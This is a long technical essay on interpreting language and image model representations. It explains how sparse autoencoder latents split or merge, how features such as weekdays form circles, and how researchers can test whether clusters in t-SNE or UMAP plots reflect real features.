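Counting dots can also overcount features. Base64 had one latent in the smallest autoencoder, three in the next, and many more in the largest. Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting*. Of the three latents, one fires mostly on letters and one mostly on digits. They could not explain the third until they decoded the strings and found that it fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text.

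Splitting therefore exposed a real distinction, but the plot can't show whether the network has three base64 features or one that varies. Plotting latents from several autoencoders together adds to the confusion. If each of the three latents consists of a general base64 direction plus an equally large perpendicular part of its own, each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general latent from the smaller autoencoder and 0.5 with each of the other two. The plot would then show four dots in a cluster, probably with the general latent near the middle, though the network may have one base64 feature or three.

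A single dot can also represent many features. One latent in a small autoencoder seemed to fire on every word that begins with the token "P". This is an odd thing for the layer to compute, since the network could respond to a single token without it. In larger autoencoders, the latent split into many latents for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the output. Latents from a smaller autoencoder may merge as well as split in a larger one, so they don't form a simple tree.

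In image models, features split partly because of how autoencoders process patches. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling an image's patches would not change the usual training loss, so the loss does not favour one latent that covers a whole lawn over several that each cover scattered parts. They added a loss term that rewards agreement between neighbouring patches, with a separate component for local detail. On artificial data with known concepts, this improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, the latents matched whole objects and regions better but lost some fine detail. The number of dots for a visual feature therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder treats neighbouring patches.

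### The days of the week

Some features may have no single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature with a separate axis for each dog breed would be reducible, because only one breed is active at a time. A position on a circle is irreducible because the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, and both coordinates are nonzero almost everywhere.

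An autoencoder could cover the plane of the circle with a few latents, but it would need at least two of them for most points, and the sparsity penalty makes that expensive. It does better with many latents that each point to one part of the circle. Suppose that activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that the autoencoder uses only the nearest of its evenly spaced latents for each:

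| Latents on the circle | Average squared error | Cosine similarity of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0.017 | 0.90 |
| 28 | 0.004 | 0.97 |

Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, so a wider autoencoder can reduce its error substantially by using more latents for the same feature. A direction plot would then have 28 dots for one feature.

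Engels and colleagues looked for such groups by linking latents with similar directions, then plotted the part of each activation that a group reconstructs. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The circles appeared on the second and third PCA axes, while the first axis measured intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

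The shared intensity direction helps hold such a group together. Suppose each day has one latent, and all seven latents share a component as long as the radius of the circle. The cosine similarity is then 0.81 between neighbouring days, 0.39 between days two apart, and 0.05 between days three apart. A program that links latents with a similarity above 0.5 would join all seven in a chain, even though the latents for Monday and Thursday are almost perpendicular.

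Trained autoencoders seem to represent curved features less neatly than this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed set of latents spans the whole curve and serves as its coordinates. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch. In *dilution*, many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small set accounts for the curve. Five autoencoder designs trained on layer 19 of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B all tended towards dilution. When the feature was the calendar year, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade.

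Labels can make the pieces look like separate features. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same research for general readers, describes a curve for temperature. A latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other, so someone reading only the labels would count two features.

The latents of one curved feature may not even form a cluster. On a circle without a shared component, latents on opposite sides have a cosine similarity of −1. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tried to sort nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, into their groups, and cosine similarity failed. The best results came from the probability that one latent fires given that another does, and from an *Ising model*, which estimates how much one latent's firing raises or lowers the chance that another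 fires, given the rest of the latents.

Exclusion matters because latents for different parts of a curve seldom fire together, and the phi coefficient barely reflects this when the latents are rare. If two latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens and never coincide, phi is −0.001, almost the same as for unrelated latents. Nine latents make a small test. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week by cosine similarity, so direction is sometimes enough, but a reader can't rely on it to group all the latents that belong to one feature.

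### One circle or seven days?

The weekday latents may belong to one circular feature or to seven ordinary features with overlapping directions. Prieto and colleagues favour the second explanation for circles like the one in their word network. That circle came from compressing features that each had a single direction.

Engels and colleagues support the first reading with experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They asked the models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, then moved the part of the activation in the circle's plane to another day's position and set the rest to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle therefore contains most of the information about the day that the models use, but seven overlapping directions in the same plane could also provide this information.

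In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between days of the week in activation space are meaningful. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved activations along it in equal steps. Steps near a day hardly affected later layers, while steps between days caused rapid changes, as if the model switched from one day to the next.

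Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the space between two days on the circle represents the time of day. Engels and colleagues had seen "very late on Monday" shift towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases with no bearing on time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

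This favours seven discrete states over a continuous ring, but only for weekdays, which are themselves discrete. Continuous properties such as temperature or colour might behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also found that the model's tendency to output the names of days accounts for much but not all of the stepwise response.

Gupta and colleagues' results also suggest that the days would blur together in an activation plot. They projected 32,799 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, onto the plane of the circle. Activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the groups overlapped. They then swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clear clusters appeared. The surrounding text had shifted all seven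 days together, which hid the clusters without changing their arrangement.

A circle may also play a smaller part in the computation than its appearance suggests. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 in layer 18, as it would in any sum, and only later converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around the circle of months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered with the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25.

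These findings are compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, because the circle can represent which month the question names while another mechanism does the addition. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

### Words in the right place but badly stored

Prieto and colleagues plotted only the words that their word network reconstructed with an R² below 0.3, and these still formed semantic clusters. In the network with 200 dimensions, the science region had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network only partially reconstructed many of its words.

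Suppose, for example, that 10% of passages are about chemistry. Each of twenty chemistry words appears in a quarter of those passages, independently of the others, and never appears elsewhere. A network with only one dimension available for these words can give them all the same direction. If a passage contains five of them, the readout for each of the twenty is 5/20 = 0.25, whether or not that word is present. Across all passages, the readout predicts each word's presence with an R² of about 0.27.

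The direction plot would show a perfect cluster of twenty dots, with cosine similarities of 1, but the network can't distinguish "acid" from "alloy". It has stored how much chemistry vocabulary a passage contains, which is closer to one feature than to twenty. The network has learned each word's position before it has the capacity to represent the word separately. Prieto and colleagues describe such positions as a best guess from the surrounding features.

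### Neighbours that never occur together

Some arrangements come from the task rather than from which features occur together. Prieto and colleagues distinguish *presence-coding* features, which record whether something is there, from *value-coding* features, which record a quantity such as latitude. Increasing a latitude gives a different place, rather than a stronger feature as it would with presence-coding.

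A small network was trained to give the direction from one city to another, choosing from eight directions, for pairs drawn from the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. For example, Seattle is north-west of Denver. Another network added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113. No pair appeared more than once, so the cities and numbers had no co-occurrence patterns that could bring their vectors together.

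Both networks nevertheless learned orderly arrangements. A linear probe, fitted to the vectors of some cities, predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The vectors for numbers formed circles, because the network had learned sines and cosines of the numbers. Prieto and colleagues then kept only the part of each vector that encodes these values, or removed only that part, and measured the accuracy:

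| | City directions | Remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the encoded values | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those values | 22.4% | 3.1% |
| Guessing at random | 12.5% | 0.9% |

Replacing over 90% of the dimensions with their averages lowered accuracy by only a few points, so the networks depended mainly on the encoded values.

t-SNE or UMAP could easily draw the cities around Los Angeles as an island, since they have nearly the same coordinates. A reader might infer a feature for Southern California, or suppose that these cities often occur in the same texts. The network would have neither. It has two coordinates, and the edge of the island would depend on where large cities happen to lie. Language models are harder to interpret, because nearby cities do occur in the same texts, so co-occurrence and coordinates could both contribute to such a cluster.

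### Combinations that look like units

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates superposition from *composition*, in which a network represents an object by combining independent features. He uses coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, on-or-off neurons could represent the sixteen objects in several ways:

| Code | Neurons | Squared distance from red circle to red square | Squared distance from red circle to blue square |
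|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per coloured shape | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| One neuron per colour and per shape | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| An arbitrary pattern for each object | 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |

A plot of activations from many slightly noisy examples could have sixteen clusters under any of these codes. Only the code with sixteen neurons has a neuron for red circles. With eight neurons, the cluster of red circles corresponds to a combination of "red" and "circle".

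Labelling the points doesn't establish whether a cluster is one feature. Olah notes that a linear probe would detect "red" perfectly in the code with sixteen neurons, although that code has no feature for red. Colouring the plot by redness would also wrongly suggest that the code has one.

In an extreme case, an activation plot alone can't distinguish ten features from 1,024. Ten on-or-off neurons can represent ten features that combine freely, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible activation patterns. The same neurons can also represent 1,024 features that never occur together, each with its own pattern. Both codes produce the same set of points.

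An autoencoder may learn latents for combinations of features. If the network represents a red circle as "red" plus "circle", an autoencoder with enough latents can give each of the sixteen combinations its own. It then activates one latent per object instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Latents for a red circle and a red square would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Each latent would have six equally close neighbours, three with its colour and three with its shape. A plot might group the latents by colour or by shape, but no point would represent red alone. The latent for "the" in machine learning text could similarly combine a feature for the word with a feature for the topic.

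### The case for clusters

In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues argued that regions of activation space are better units of meaning than directions. Each ReLU neuron in the following layers is on for some activations and off for others, with a boundary in between. These boundaries cut the space into a huge number of small regions called *polytopes*. Within a polytope, the network applies a single linear function plus a constant. Between neighbouring polytopes, only one neuron switches on or off, so the network applies almost the same function in both.

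By contrast, the network can process activations along the same direction differently. When Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden activation for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified the photograph as a cheetah. They concluded that inputs with similar meanings should lie in nearby polytopes, and that small regions should therefore be *monosemantic*, meaning that everything in them shares one recognisable meaning.

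To check this, they clustered activations from an image classifier and from GPT-2 with HDBSCAN, a program that groups points in dense areas and labels the rest as noise. Most of the clusters were monosemantic, including ones for particular kinds of animal, strings of DNA and specific emotional states. Clustering by which neurons were on or off also worked.

This is good evidence that groups of similar activations tend to make sense, but weaker evidence that each group corresponds to one feature, since several features that occur together can also produce a single cluster. Black and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method for finding directions, and conceded that most of those it found were monosemantic. Their results therefore don't show that regions must replace directions.

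Later attempts to cluster latent directions with HDBSCAN also produced sensible clusters, but left most latents out. HDBSCAN labeled over 90% of latents as noise in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and placed at most about 35% in clusters in GPT-2 Small. One cluster had seventeen latents for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern". Another had seven latents for days of the week and one for "yesterday", and a third had five for different uses of the word "side". The latents within each cluster are clearly related, but in different ways. The compass latents share a topic, while the "side" latents share a word with several meanings.

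### Does the map lie outside superposition?

In an essay written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Jake Mendel argued that this kind of order is a problem for the theory of superposition. He imagined a perfect autoencoder with an accurate description of every latent. Suppose someone knows these descriptions, when each latent fires and how the latents correlate, and rebuilds the activation space with randomly chosen directions. If superposition were the whole explanation, a network should work as well with the rebuilt space as with the original.

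Mendel thought that descriptions of the latents would not capture everything important, because the placement of their directions also contains information. Days of the week have similar directions, but they also lie in order. If descriptions were enough, a UMAP plot of the latents should be a random mess, but it has rich structure. Feature splitting also shows that position depends on meaning. He thought it quite possible that a new theory would replace superposition altogether. In a space where distance tracked meaning, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about boats and about other blue things. An autoencoder could find latents for "blue" and "boat" there, but these clusters would result from the arrangement rather than be the components it is built from.

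The bag-of-words results counter much of this argument. Each feature in that network has only one direction, so the network's clusters and circle of months arose within superposition, from realistic correlations between features. Such patterns alone don't require a new theory.

Mendel had allowed for correlations, but he doubted that a huge table of them counts as an explanation. One reader objected that this concession gives "the entire game away", since the correlations nearly determine the directions. The objection goes too far, because the arrangement of the twelve artificial months changed with the size of the layer even though their correlations stayed the same.

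Correlation also doesn't explain the arrangement of value-coding features, which comes from the task even when the inputs are uncorrelated. The bag-of-words results don't show whether later layers of a language model use the placement of features, which was Mendel's main concern. The evidence from calendars is mixed, since moving an activation around the circle changes the answer, but Llama adds months as ordinary numbers.

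Whichever theory turns out to be right, a cluster of latents supports the hypothesis that its members share a word, a topic, an effect on the output or a curved feature. Engels and colleagues used clusters this way when they sorted GPT-2's latents into 1,000 clusters and ranked them by how irreducible their reconstructed activations looked. The days of the week, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th, so the ranking narrowed the 1,000 clusters to a few dozen worth examining. They were unsure whether the high-scoring clusters they could not interpret contain multi-dimensional features that they failed to recognise.

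## How to test what a cluster contains

To find out what a cluster contains, a researcher has to examine the vectors behind the plot, and then the network that computed them. Suppose someone runs 2,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B, keeps the layer 12 activations for five tokens from each, and plots the 10,000 activations using t-SNE with a perplexity of 30. One island has 300 dots. The first few the researcher looks up come from passages about chemistry, so the obvious guess is that the island corresponds to a chemistry feature.

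### Looking for the group in the original space

If the island is real, its 300 activations also form a group in the original 2,304 dimensions. Suppose the squared distance averages 64 between two tokens in the island, and 80 between one of them and a token in the nearest other group. The distances are then about 8 and 8.9, which gives a silhouette score of roughly 0.1. This is low, but in so many dimensions a small, consistent difference can separate two groups completely.

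Counting neighbours is more sensitive. By chance, about 3% of a token's ten nearest neighbours would be in the island. Suppose the actual share for the island's tokens is 94%. Part of the excess comes from choosing the 300 tokens by their position on the plot. t-SNE places neighbours close together, so any compact patch of 300 dots contains many of its own neighbours. The fair comparison is with patches of the same size from the middle of a shapeless region. The island is unusual if those patches average 50%, but not if they average 90%.

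To show how strong the separation is, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* uses a matrix of all the pairwise distances, with the members of each group listed together. A group appears as a block of lower values, and a faint block means weak separation. Two blocks inside the island would mean that the plot had merged two groups. Neighbour counts can't measure the strength of the separation, because an impostor dataset has the same neighbours in the same order.

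*DRtool* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) offers a significance test for whether two groups of points are separate. The program builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point. It then counts the paths that cross from one group to the other, since separate groups should have few crossings. For comparison, it repeatedly scatters random points evenly through a box with the spread of the sparser group, cuts the box in half and counts the crossings between the halves.

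The test rarely gives a false positive, with only two in 500 simulations where there was no gap between the groups. But it often misses real divisions. For two kinds of immune cell that UMAP had drawn apart, the p-value was 0.87 with 242 cells, and it fell below 0.01 only after Lin and Fukuyama drew 5,000 cells from the same class. A high p-value with 300 tokens is therefore only weak evidence that the groups are not separate. Tokens are easier to collect than cells, and ten times as many documents would provide about 3,000 tokens of the island's kind.

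De Bodt and colleagues still list validating visible clusters as an open problem in the field, so no single test is standard. If the island passes all of these tests, it is probably not an artifact of the plot. The tests don't identify what the 300 tokens share, which could be as trivial as their position in the document.

### Why agreement between plots is weak evidence

Repeating t-SNE with another random seed tests only the optimisation, because the affinities stay the same. Changing the perplexity changes the neighbours' weights, and changing the metric can change which points are neighbours. If a cluster appears with Euclidean distance but not with cosine similarity, its tokens may have little in common except activations of unusual length.

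*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* provides a way to check individual dots. It adds one new point, keeps all the others fixed in the plot, and computes where the new one would land. As the new point moves steadily from one cluster to another in the original space, its position in the plot can jump. Two scores measure this for the existing dots:

- The *perturbation score* is how far a dot moves when its vector changes moderately. High scores mark inputs that belong between two groups but that the plot has placed firmly in one.
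- The *singularity score* is how sensitive a dot is to a minute change. High scores are common when a low perplexity has broken the plot into fragments, so the paper advises raising the perplexity at least until their number stops falling steeply.

The method assumes that adding one point hardly moves the others. In the paper's tests, removing a point changed the plot by 3% to 7%. The assumption fails for some points. When Bergam and colleagues placed a point at the average of two Gaussian clouds, it destroyed both clusters.

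Agreement between t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP plots is weaker confirmation than researchers often assume, because the three methods work in similar ways. De Bodt and colleagues point out that t-SNE and UMAP both essentially draw a graph of nearest neighbours, with stronger attraction in UMAP. PaCMAP, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, also pulls neighbours together and pushes distant points apart. To preserve the overall layout, it attracts some moderately close "mid-near" pairs as well. According to *Curvature Augmented Manifold Embedding and Learning* (2024), these pairs act much like ordinary neighbours and barely change the final plot for many datasets.

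All three plots may show the same false cluster if a single dimension with huge values or an earlier PCA step has distorted the list of neighbours. The distance matrix is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a layout, but the researcher has to compute it from the pre-PCA activations.

### Frequency or co-occurrence

The next step is to find out why the island exists, which requires an estimate of the features. Suppose the researcher has an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, of which 40 are active on each token, all with strength 1 and nearly perpendicular directions. Twelve latents stand out because each is active on 240 of the 300 tokens in the island but only 97 of the other 9,700. Before experimenting with these latents, the researcher should plot the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. If the island is missing from that plot, it depends on something the autoencoder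 failed to capture, and experiments with latents can't explain it.

Three comparisons then separate the possible causes:

| Comparison | Frequencies | Co-occurrence | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a new sample with equal groups | Equalised | Kept | Kept |
| Shuffle each latent's values across tokens | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Give each latent another direction | Kept | Kept | Replaced |

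For the first comparison, the researcher might draw 300 tokens from each of ten topics, including chemistry. If sport spread across the original plot with 3,000 dots but now forms an island like the chemistry one, the two looked different only because of their frequencies. The sample must contain new tokens, because copies of old ones are at distance zero from each other and form false clumps. It also can't equalise the frequencies of all the latents at once, because choosing a token for one latent brings in the 39 others that are active on it.

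Shuffling starts from a table with one row per token and one column per latent. The researcher shuffles each column separately, rebuilds the activations from the shuffled table, and plots them. Each latent is still active on 337 tokens, but those tokens no longer depend on where the other latents are active. Before shuffling, nearly every token in the island had at least four of the twelve latents active. Afterward, only about five of the 10,000 tokens do, so the island disappears. If a single strong latent had caused the island, the shuffled plot would contain a similar island of random tokens.

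The third comparison adapts an experiment from *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) that moved every latent's values to another latent, using the same random reassignment for all inputs. Reconstruction became much worse in three language models. The paper notes that this doesn't show that the latents are interpretable, because a meaningless set of learned directions could be just as sensitive. In a plot, the reassignment tests whether the island depends on overlap between particular directions. The twelve latents in the example are nearly perpendicular and still fire together afterwards, so the island should remain. Li and colleagues used random directions for a similar purpose when they compared lobes with directions.

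A separate comparison tests whether a cluster's tokens come from unusually few documents. If the 300 tokens were scattered at random, they would come from about 280 of the 2,000 documents, but the actual number could be as low as 60. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) measures how far latents persist within a document. It counts how often a latent is active in both of two adjacent chunks of text, then subtracts the same count for pairs of matching length from different documents. Latents with a large difference persist within documents, so an island that depends on them may reflect a few long articles instead of a general property of text.

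All these comparisons treat latents as if they were features. If one latent mixes two correlated features, as in feature hedging, shuffling moves both together. An island caused by their co-occurrence would remain in the plot after shuffling, and the researcher would wrongly attribute it to a single feature.

### What the points have in common

Colouring the dots by token, position in the document, document length and activation length is a useful first step, because it can rule out the simplest explanations. De Bodt and colleagues describe unusually elongated shapes that appear when someone leaves the sample numbers in the data.

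A list of the tokens in the island can make it look more varied than it is. If half of the 300 dots are the token "acid" and the rest are 150 different tokens, the island has 151 distinct tokens but an effective number of only about 24, computed in the same way as perplexity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used a similar measure on about a quarter of the latents in one autoencoder, which lay mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions. These latents had no common topic, but each fired on an effective number of fewer than 100 tokens, while some of the other latents reached 1,000.

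In the example, 270 of the island's 300 tokens (90%) come from chemistry passages. But the whole sample has 670 such tokens, so the island contains only 40% of them, which suggests that the first guess was wrong.

A linear probe can test this guess. The researcher trains it to recognise chemistry using only tokens outside the island, then applies it to the tokens inside. If it separates the 270 chemistry tokens from the other 30, and also recognises chemistry in new tokens from outside, the network has a readable chemistry direction, but the island's boundary doesn't follow it. A probe trained on the island alone is useless unless it is tested on new tokens, because a linear probe in 2,304 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of 300 points perfectly.

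Probes can also succeed for superficial reasons. Shi and colleagues describe work on models trained on chess games, in which an autoencoder's latents seemed to recover the board with a score of 0.52 at layer 1, but the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces on their starting squares. In a model with random weights, probes for whether a player may still castle scored 0.89, because the answer correlates with the move number. For the chemistry island, the researcher can run the same documents through a copy of Gemma with random weights. If the island persists and the probe still succeeds, both results come from the tokens and the network's architecture, not from anything the network learned.

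The latents then suggest a better description. Suppose the twelve latents respond to units, subscripts, chemical formulas and amounts such as "5 mg", and the 30 tokens from other topics come from recipes and medicine leaflets. "Quantities and formulas in technical text" describes the island better than "chemistry".

With 16,384 latents, some will be overrepresented in the island by chance. A latent active on 1% of all tokens should fire on about three of the island's 300 tokens. If all the latents were that frequent, about one would fire on 12 or more by chance. Latents that fire on 240 are far above what chance would produce.

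The researcher can also check whether the list is nearly complete. Two tokens in the island share on average 12 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 7.7 of the twelve latents. Each shared latent lowers their squared distance by 2, for a total of about 15. The observed difference was 80 − 64 = 16, so the twelve latents account for nearly all of it.

The list may still depend on the autoencoder's random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that don't recur in other runs often respond to punctuation, formatting or fragments of words. A subscript latent could easily be one of these, so the list should come from at least two runs.

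### Whether the network uses it

A probe can read a property from the activations even if the network doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and a successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

For the island, the researcher can subtract the average activation of all the other tokens from the island's average and scale the result to length one. Call this direction v. To remove it from an activation h, they replace h with

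h′ = h − (v · h − m)v

where m is the average of v · h over all the tokens. Setting the value to m instead of zero keeps the activation closer to its usual range. To add the direction, they take tokens outside the island and move them along v by the distance between the two averages, about 2.7 in the example. The outcome might be the change in the probability that the next token is a number or a unit. Prieto and colleagues made similar cuts in their city network.

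Any large change to an activation can affect the output, so the researcher also needs to make changes of the same size along random directions for comparison. In a convincing result, removing v makes units less likely but doesn't change, say, the language or grammar of the text. Even then, v may not be one feature, because it is an equal mixture of twelve latents. Removing v from a token with only one of these latents lowers that latent's value by just a twelfth, so the researcher should also remove the latents one at a time. If removing one makes a unit less likely to follow and removing another makes a closing bracket less likely, the island contains at least two features.

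If removing v changes nothing, the network may still use the feature. The same information may be available along other directions, or later layers may compensate for the loss. Adding too much of v can change the output even if the network doesn't use the feature, because the activation may end up in a region that never normally occurs.

### Easy passes with random autoencoders

A test that relies on latents can succeed even when the latents are poor estimates of the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this by training three kinds of constrained autoencoder on real activations. In the first, they fixed the latents' directions at random. In the second, they fixed at random the matrix that determines when latents fire. In the third, each latent's direction could change, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

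For interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to guess which of 100 passages activated the latent. Guesses for the handicapped autoencoders were right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for fully trained ones. Results on other tests for one autoencoder design, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, were:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
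|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Firing matrix fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the best single latent predicts a property such as sentiment or language. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance. Causal editing swaps latent values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The score depends on whether the model's answer about the country changes while its other answers stay the same.

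The table also shows that no handicapped autoencoder matched the trained one on everything. The high scores of the one that came closest may reflect some real learning, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, far above the 0.02 that is typical by chance. The result for fully random directions is the stronger warning, because they scored 0.69 on probing with no learned directions.

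Shi and colleagues add that the editing test is informative only at this layer. At layer 19, and in Llama-3-8B, trained and handicapped autoencoders both scored about 0.5. An edit that changed nothing would get the same score, because it would completely fail the first criterion and fully meet the second. They also cite a stricter test on GPT-2 of whether changing a few latents could reproduce the effect of changing the names in a sentence. Random directions did markedly worse than trained ones on that test.

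The researcher could train the same three baselines for the island and list their latents too. If an autoencoder with random directions also has a dozen latents that fire mainly on these 300 tokens and have tidy descriptions, the descriptions confirm that the tokens are alike but are not evidence that the network has a dozen matching features.

### Graphs and layered maps

Some of the trouble comes from relying on a single scatter plot. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a graph called a *ball mapper*, which is computed in the original space. The program draws a ball of a chosen radius around one point, then around another point that no ball covers yet, until every point is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a point.

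With points at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11 on a line and a radius of 1.5, the first ball is centered at 0 and contains the points at 0 and 1. The second is centered at 2 and contains those at 1, 2 and 3, and the third is centered at 10 and contains those at 10 and 11. The nodes for the first two balls are linked because both balls contain the point at 1, and the third node is separate. If t-SNE cut a continuous group in two, a chain of overlapping balls could still connect the pieces.

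Yan and colleagues applied the method to latents from Gemma 2 2B, so their plot is a kind of direction plot. One node contained three latents for music albums. Two of these were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP plot misrepresented how close they were. Another node contained latents for sugar, honey and bees, and lay between the food latents and the animal latents.

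The graph also has distortions. Two perpendicular latents can share a node, because each can have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the centre of the ball. The radius is also hard to choose when nearly all the directions are about equally far apart, because a slight increase can take a ball from almost empty to almost full. The program reduces this problem by shrinking the radius in steps of 10% until no node has more than five latents, but the limit of five is arbitrary.

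In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) use a hierarchical version of UMAP to make a large set of latents easier to explore. The method links neighbouring points as UMAP does, then follows random walks along the links. The points the walks visit most often become landmarks, and only these appear on the next level up. Selecting a landmark shows the points around it on the level below. In a map of 36,864 latents from the small language model SmolLM2, selecting one landmark showed 20 latents for markers and symbols, with separate groups for programming symbols, placeholders and list separators.

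This map, however, arranges the latents by the similarity of descriptions that a language model wrote for them, not by their directions. Two latents with perpendicular directions will be neighbours if their descriptions are alike. The map is also meant to help users find rare features, which it identifies partly by how few points surround a landmark. But the number of surrounding points measures how unusual a description is, not how often the latent fires.

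The descriptions themselves can also create similarities. The prompt marked the activating words with double angle brackets, and some descriptions mention those brackets as if they were part of the original text. One refers to command words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". Some latents may therefore be in the cluster of markers and symbols only because of how the prompt presented the examples.
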